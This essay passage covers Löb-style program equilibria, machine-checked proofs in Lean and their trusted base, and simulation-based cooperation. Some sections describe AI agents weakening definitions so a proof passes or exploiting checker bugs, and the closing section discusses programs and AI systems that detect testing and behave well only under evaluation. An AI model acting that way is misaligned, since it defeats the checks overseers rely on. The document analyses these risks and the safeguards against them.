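The error is an intuition failure by the standard used here, since experts recorded a confident answer and a proof contradicted it. It is striking because Critch and colleagues had just warned readers about tempting mistakes of this kind. They go on to use the bounded Löb theorem to prove that two DIMCIDs defect. The agent that took $5 instead of $10 made the same kind of mistake, because its own choice made a statement of the form "if I do this, then..." true.

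Lean has checked the refutation, but it takes only four lines, so a person could have found it by hand. Formalization probably helped mainly because the team wanted to determine what every program in its collection does against every other, so it had to prove even the easy cases.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Their argument depends on swapping the symbols for the two actions throughout a proof in S. They included the axiom about the two symbols in both orders so that the swap leaves the length of that proof unchanged.

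An informal proof could easily miss a further difficulty. Sentences in S can refer to a program only by its code number. Suppose DUPOC's code number is 4,217. That number contains neither action symbol, so exchanging the symbols leaves it unchanged. The exchanged sentence would still be about DUPOC, but the argument needs a sentence about CUPOD.

The solution is to give programs names that contain the action symbols.

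1. Take the smaller of the two code numbers for DUPOC and CUPOD, and call it r.
2. Define a function that takes a program's code and puts two given actions in place of "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the program.
3. Name one of the programs "r with the actions in the order *cooperate, defect*", and the other "r with the actions in the order *defect, cooperate*".

Swapping the symbols now turns each name into the other, so a proof about DUPOC becomes a proof about CUPOD, as the symmetry argument requires.

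The theorem holds for every search limit, but only for the proof system S. Critch and colleagues had left the proof system mostly unspecified. In a system that writes 0 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect", swapping the two actions could change the length of a proof, so the argument would not apply as it stands.

### The cases that remain open

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes for 69 of the 78 pairs in a table of matches among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove that another program's search fails.

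The bounded PrudentBot ran into this difficulty. A program called AntiBot, which plays against its own copy, shows why a proof of failure may not fit within the limit. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, so S would have proved something false. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
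2. Suppose S could always prove, within k symbols, what a program does after a search of length k fails. Then S could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects.
3. But AntiBot would find that proof and cooperate, which contradicts line 1.

This is Gödel's sentence "I am not provable" turned into a program. It shows that a short proof of failure isn't always available, but it doesn't show whether one is available in a particular match.

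One unresolved match is between DUPOC and CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's. Against DUPOC, CupodTrollBot's search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Otherwise it defects and exploits a cooperator. A short enough proof of CupodTrollBot's cooperation would also settle the open question about S's consistency that makes PrudentBot's matches uncertain.

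In Lean, each of the nine cases is a theorem with two branches, one for each answer, so the reader can see exactly what is missing. In an informal paper, a phrase like "the search clearly fails" might have hidden the uncertainty.

### Gödel's theorems, checked by machine

Natarajan Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986. He replaced numbers with finite sets built up from the empty set, which makes coding formulas easier. Russell O'Connor published a proof for arithmetic in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. Because Coq's logic is stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA), he could also prove in it that PA is consistent, so the theorem applied to PA with no further assumption.

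Lawrence Paulson's proof in Isabelle, published in 2014, was apparently the first to cover the second theorem, which is much harder to check. The hard part is Fact 3, which also took up most of the Lean code about DUPOC. Paulson observed that existing proofs of the second theorem lacked detail, which he had to supply.

These projects corrected the account of what the proofs of Gödel's theorems require, but none found the theorems to be wrong. Paulson's version, for example, covered only systems whose axioms are true. In 2019 Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel separated the general argument from the details of any one system, and improved Paulson's proof so that it no longer needed this assumption. Their result is closer to the usual understanding of Gödel's theorem, which covers consistent systems whether or not their axioms are true.

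Löb's theorem has a shorter history of this kind. Gross began a formal proof built around a quine at a MIRI workshop in June 2015, with help from Benja Fallenstein. In the published code, *lob*, this part is described as only "a start". The code also contains a second version that takes the main facts about provability as axioms.

### A paradox in a theory of abstract objects

Machine checking has also uncovered a new contradiction. The philosopher Edward Zalta developed a theory in which abstract objects, such as Sherlock Holmes, have properties in two ways. Holmes *encodes* being a detective, because that is part of the character, but doesn't *exemplify* it, because no actual detective is Holmes. For any collection of properties, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly those properties.

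The theory has to prevent a version of Russell's paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify, and let *a* be the abstract object that encodes only K.

1. Suppose *a* exemplifies K. Then *a* encodes some property that it doesn't exemplify. It encodes only K, so it doesn't exemplify K.
2. Suppose *a* doesn't exemplify K. Then *a* encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, namely K. So it does exemplify K.

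Zalta blocked this by not allowing definitions of properties to use "encodes". In 2017 Daniel Kirchner, then a student in Berlin, was putting the theory into Isabelle and found a way around the ban. It didn't apply inside a phrase such as "the thing that...". Take a property G that everything has, and define a new property of x as follows:

*the thing that is identical to x, and encodes some property it doesn't exemplify, has G.*

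If x encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, the phrase picks out x, and x has G. Otherwise the phrase picks out nothing, and the statement is false. The new property therefore applies to exactly the things K was meant to apply to, so the contradiction returns. Zalta wrote about the discovery with Kirchner and Christoph Benzmüller, and revised the theory.

Quine's *Mathematical Logic* had failed in a similar way, because a carefully worded restriction did not cover one kind of phrase. Rosser found that loophole without a computer. Formalizing Zalta's theory made its loophole easier to find because Kirchner had to spell out which phrases the rules permit.

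### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is the one people care about. Levine imagines an AI tool that produces a correct formal proof of something weaker than its user intended.

Small changes to the wording of a statement can have large effects. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. It states that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Someone who forgot to exclude those zeros would have written a false statement, and would find out when every attempt to prove it failed. Accidentally writing a trivially true statement is more dangerous. "Every zero with real part greater than 1 has real part 1/2" looks similar to the hypothesis, but it is true only because there are no zeros in that region, and a proof assistant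 would accept a short proof of it.

Another risk is that an AI agent that can't prove a theorem might change a definition until it can. Suppose an agent can't show that two DUPOCs cooperate, so it changes the definition of length to count every proof as one symbol long. Every provable sentence then has a proof within any limit, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem is enough to prove cooperation, and Lean accepts the proof. But infinitely many proofs now fit within the limit, so no program could finish searching them.

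Duclaux and colleagues took several precautions. People designed the definitions and statements. One short file restates the ten definitions, and Lean checks that it agrees with the rest of the code. Theorems about matches have to follow a fixed template, or the build fails. The team also proved that only finitely many proofs have length at most k, which would be false under the altered definition. Proving simple facts like this is a good way to test whether a definition means what it should.

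### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Even a correct kernel doesn't help if a proof relies on something the kernel never checked. The security firm Trail of Bits showed this in September 2026 in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s is long and difficult, and Anthropic's formal version runs to 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' “proof” was a few lines long, and Lean marked it as checked.

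It used a Lean command called `native_decide`. Lean normally evaluates an expression by following its definitions. This can be slow, so `native_decide` translates the expression into machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. That is safe only if the machine code always gives the same answer as the definitions.

The firm found an exception in a function that cuts a piece out of a text, starting at a given position. The two methods gave different results when that position was extremely far past the end of the text.

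1. By the definition, the piece is empty.
2. According to the machine code, the piece is the whole text.
3. So an empty text equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel had worked correctly, since each step followed from the axioms it was given. The check mark didn't show the problem, but Lean's list of the theorem's axioms did, because it contained a fourth axiom from `native_decide` in addition to the three standard ones.

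Using `native_decide` makes Lean's compiler part of the trusted base. While trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, Trail of Bits found an ordinary bug that made the source and the running program disagree. Thompson's compiler had also done this, but he designed it to. The Lean developers merged a fix for the most urgent part within about three hours and corrected the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

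### Who checks the checker?

The kernel can have bugs, and so can a program that checks the kernel. The same regress made people think that nobody could defend against Thompson's attack, and the first answer is again to use several independent programs. Lean can export a proof as a file for other checkers to read. A faulty proof then passes only if every checker makes a mistake that allows it.

Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that checkers rarely had serious bugs until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. A brief spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other checkers and other proof assistants. Some worried that an agent might secretly exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of independent checkers, went live in April, according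 to Lean's timeline. By December it included 36 checkers.

Independent checkers could still share a mistake, for example if their authors copied the same method. A stronger safeguard is to prove that a checker follows the rules. Mario Carneiro wrote the checker Lean4Lean in Lean itself, partly so that he could work towards proving this. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with such a proof.

Even then, the checker has to be compiled, and the compiler could insert a hidden change. CakeML addresses this problem for another programming language, ML. Its developers proved that the compiler's machine code does what the source specifies. They also produced the compiler's own binary by calculation inside a proof assistant, so no ordinary compiler could have altered it in translation. In 2022 the Candle project used CakeML to extend the guarantee to the machine code of a complete proof assistant.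 Candle's users still have to trust the hardware and the system in which the developers carried out the proofs.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a proof assistant can prove about itself, though less than people might expect. A proof assistant can prove that a checker applies certain rules correctly, but a consistent proof assistant can't prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction. In 2006 John Harrison proved the logic of the proof assistant HOL Light consistent in two ways. One required adding an axiom to the system used for the proof, and the other required removing an axiom from the logic being proved consistent.

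### The checks on the Riemann hypothesis

A case from November 2026 combined all these safeguards. On the 20th, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

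People had to read the statement but not the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. The community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

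Individual mathematicians ran their own checks, including Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and Rubinstein (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The table shows what the main checks guarded against.

| What could have gone wrong | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| The theorem states something else | Two tools matched it to Mathlib's statement |
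| The proof relies on an extra assumption | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Somebody altered the library | Sutherland found all 8,322 Mathlib files identical to the official ones |
| Part of the proof bypassed the kernel | The kernel accepted all 175,187 files when it rechecked them |
| The kernel has a bug | The independent checkers nanoda, con-leche and Lean4Lean accepted the proof |

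Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug behind the false proof of Fermat's theorem. The bug made no difference because the proof didn't use `native_decide`, as its list of axioms showed.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is based on the same family of models that had helped find the proof. The verdicts came from ordinary programs that anyone could rerun, and dozens of people reported compiling the proof successfully. Using a related model would have been a serious weakness if they had asked it for its opinion.

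The checks established that the hypothesis is true, but they didn't explain why. Rubinstein began writing an account for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long, and it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove.

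## What simulation and small calculations catch and miss

The quickest way to convince someone that a program can print its own text is to run one that does. The forty-character Python program finishes in a fraction of a second, and anyone can compare its output with its source without understanding how the program works. Cox's run of Thompson's compiler was just as convincing.

Agents that reason about each other are harder to test by simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that if two programs each begin by running the other, the chain of simulations never ends.

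### Sometimes cooperating without looking

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a simple repair. His program, called GroundedFairBot here, occasionally cooperates without running its opponent.

```
GroundedFairBot, reading an opponent X:
    with probability 0.05: cooperate
    otherwise: run X against GroundedFairBot, and copy X's move
```

When two GroundedFairBots meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a 5% chance of ending it by cooperating. The chain is 19 simulations deep on average and goes deeper than 100 in about 0.6% of matches. The probability that it never ends is zero. Every program above the last one copies its move, so both players cooperate.

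With the payoffs used for DUPOC, nobody gains by switching to another program. A player who defects with probability q gains q points on average, but makes GroundedFairBot defect with probability 0.95q. The player loses 2 points each time GroundedFairBot defects, so the average loss is 1.9q. However, GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5% of the time and averages 0.95 points, while DUPOC gets 1. Lowering that 5% to 1% reduces the loss but lengthens the average chain to 99 simulations.

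GroundedFairBot is far more practical than DUPOC because it only has to run its opponent. It can play against a large neural network even though it might be impossible to prove anything useful about that network.

The obvious version for three players doesn't work. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider programs that run both of the others unless they cooperate outright. With a probability of 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, so their number tends to grow. Let f be the probability that a program finishes. It finishes if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations finish, so

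f = 0.05 + 0.95f².

The solutions are 1 and 1/19. The correct one is 1/19, because the probability of finishing within a given depth starts at 0.05 and never rises above 1/19, so the program runs forever about 95% of the time. Anyone who assumed the two-player repair would carry over could have found the mistake with this one equation.

### What simulating agents can achieve

Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by having each program set in advance how deep its simulations will go. A program receives a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below 0.05. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs therefore get smaller counts, so the process has to stop. The program then treats the simulated moves as earlier rounds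 of a repeated game, so it can punish a player who defected.

If all the players share one list of random numbers, such programs can achieve any average payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. The programs can be chosen so that no player gains by switching to a different one.

Some of these outcomes require a shared list. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Defecting in return doesn't help either, because two pirates who defect can get 14 each. So both of the other pirates have to notice a defection and respond together.

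Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs cannot keep all three pirates cooperating if each program uses separate random numbers. A program detects a defection only if its simulations go deeper than the defector's.

1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it reaches that depth.
2. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2 has to notice often enough. This works out to reaching depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time.
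3. Now suppose pirate 2 defects at depth t + 1 instead. By the same calculation, pirate 1 has to reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time.
4. But t was the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches that often, so this is impossible.

### Calculating what nobody can run

DUPOC's search through all proofs would take far too long to run. But if the search has no length limit, a pencil-and-paper method can determine what DUPOC does. Barasz and colleagues used this method in 2014, and two of them wrote a program that checked the paper's results. Arbital's *Modal combat* introduces the method.

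The method works for agents that examine each other only by asking what PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, can prove about their moves. It fills in a table one level at a time.

- At level 0, every claim counts as provable.
- At level n, a claim counts as provable if it was true at all lower levels.
- Each agent's code then determines its move at that level.
- The move that eventually stays the same is the agent's real move.

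Level 0 describes an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. At level 2, it proves that it proves its own inconsistency, and so on. The real PA is sound, so it does none of these things, and the levels get closer to it as they go up. PA proves a claim about such agents exactly when the claim is true at every level.

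Here are the tables for two matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Level | DUPOC | its copy | | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | | C | D |
| 1 | C | C | | D | C |
| 2 | C | C | | D | C |
| 3 | C | C | | D | C |

In the first match, both programs find their "proof" at level 0 and cooperate. At level 1, each has cooperated at every lower level, so cooperation counts as provable and both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every later level, so two DUPOCs cooperate.

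In the second match, DUPOC cooperates at level 0 because "CUPOD cooperates" counts as provable, and CUPOD defects because "DUPOC defects" also counts as provable. Both claims are false at level 0, so neither counts as provable at any later level. From then on both programs take their default actions, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues later proved the same outcome for searches of limited length.

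The tables guard against the mistake of finding two consistent accounts and choosing the wrong one. Level 0 is fixed and each later level depends only on lower levels, so there is only one way to fill in the table. The tables also turn Löb's theorem into ordinary induction. Suppose □φ → φ is true at every level. At level 0, □φ is true, so φ is true. At level 1, □φ is true because φ is true at every lower level, so φ is true again. The same argument applies at each higher level.

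The levels also make it easy to see why PrudentBot needs the stronger system PA+Con. Against a program that always defects, PrudentBot cooperates at level 0, where everything counts as provable, and defects from level 1 on. When PrudentBot meets its copy, it has to confirm that the copy would defect against that program. A check in plain PA fails because it includes level 0, where the copy cooperates. PA+Con excludes level 0, the only level at which PA is inconsistent, so the check succeeds there.

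### The published error in two rows

DIMCID defects if it can prove "if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues wrongly expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. The table for this match is very short.

| Level | DIMCID's move | Is "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | yes, because DIMCID doesn't cooperate |
| 1 | D | yes, for the same reason |

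At level 0 everything counts as provable, so DIMCID defects, which makes the statement true. The statement therefore counts as provable at level 1, and DIMCID defects again. Every later level repeats level 1, so calculating these two levels is enough to show that DIMCID always defects.

The method had been in print for eight years when the wrong answer appeared. A table for unlimited search doesn't prove anything about DIMCID with a length limit, but anyone who had spent a minute on the table would have seen that it conflicted with the published answer and looked again.

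### The 2013 tournament

Programs that are simple enough to run can also compete directly. In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered 21 programs written in the programming language Scheme in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each program could read or run its opponent's source code within a time limit. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave the example of a program that cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with one particular version of CooperateBot.

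Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read their opponents' source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports that some entries were fairly intricate, but that the top three ignored the source code and moved at random. Each pair of programs met only once, so luck had a large effect. A reader then reran the whole tournament 100 times, which took a day of computer time.

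| Entry | What it did | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | moved at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | moved at random | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | moved at random | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | ran a complicated test that no opponent passed, so always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

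The three CooperateBots were identical, so their scores differed only by luck, and the differences disappeared in the reruns. The random programs also lost their lead, to two programs that almost always defected. Reading source code made mutual cooperation possible in theory but produced little of it in practice. Mennen was "kind of disappointed" and doubted that a second tournament would go better without better rules. Several entrants said they hadn't expected so much random play. The entrant who wrote the complicated test, for example, had designed it for a field full of programs that simulate each other.

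The tournament exposed practical problems that the theorems don't cover. One program based on PrudentBot crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other code. Another entrant had noticed that their program cooperated with a program that always defects, but defected against a copy of itself, and didn't bother to change it. With 21 amateur entries, the scores also depended heavily on who happened to take part, so they are weak evidence of which strategy is best.

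### One trial is not enough

Random programs did well partly because a trial run doesn't reveal what an unpredictable program will do next. The program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

An example from Cooper and colleagues shows how much a second trial can help. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program and sends the money only if the simulated program returns $4.

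If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, it passes the test with probability 1 − q and then earns 2 + 4q dollars on average. Its expected earnings are

(1 − q)(2 + 4q).

This is $2 for a program that is never greedy but $2.25 for one that is greedy a quarter of the time, so occasional cheating pays. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the money, the expected earnings become

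(1 − q)²(2 + 4q),

which is never more than $2. Two trials are therefore enough to make honesty the best policy. They are possible here because player 2's program doesn't simulate player 1's. If two GroundedFairBots each ran the other twice, they would have the same trouble stopping as three players who all simulate each other.

### When small cases point the wrong way

Small trials of DUPOC would have confirmed the wrong answer. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 10¹⁸ texts of nine characters, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 32 years to go through them. No proof about DUPOC fits into nine characters, because a proof has to include the statement it proves. Two DUPOCs would therefore defect at any search limit such a computer could test, as 95% of the people surveyed predicted. They start to cooperate only at some larger, unknown limit. Levine proposes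 using a weak proof system and two explicitly written agents, and tabulating the smallest limit at which the agents cooperate. That would give the first actual figure for such a limit, though not for the systems in the theorems.

The level-by-level tables can also change after many identical rows. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, each with a built-in delay. With a delay of 1,000, WaitFairBot defects against CooperateBot at levels 0 to 1,000 and cooperates from level 1,001 on. Someone who stopped after a thousand rows would give the wrong answer. For unlimited searches this risk is manageable, because one can calculate how many levels are enough from the two agents' code.

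A result for unlimited searches may not hold for limited ones. For example, CupodTrollBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD's. Against DUPOC, it defects at level 0 and cooperates from level 1 on. Because of that first defection, DUPOC defects from level 1 on and exploits CupodTrollBot. With limited searches, Duclaux and colleagues had to leave this match open, and DUPOC may cooperate, contrary to the table.

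### Programs that can tell they are being tested

GroundedFairBot relies on its opponent behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real match. An opponent that could distinguish the two would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match. GroundedFairBot would then cooperate every time and get 0, while its opponent would get 3.

In Cooper and colleagues' model, a simulated program receives random numbers that look just like those in a real match, so its input doesn't reveal the simulation. Real programs may have other clues, such as the time. Quinn's tournament entry waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. Quinn had heard that opponents might remove such delays before a trial run, so he also made the program check the clock, hoping to fool them. No opponent removed the delay, and the check had no effect.

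Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player likes, the programs can't sustain any outcome that wasn't already an equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. Testing programs on a fixed set of inputs puts the players in this position if a program can distinguish those inputs from the ones in the real match, because it can pass every test and then do something else. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind doesn't help, since the system can behave well in all of them.
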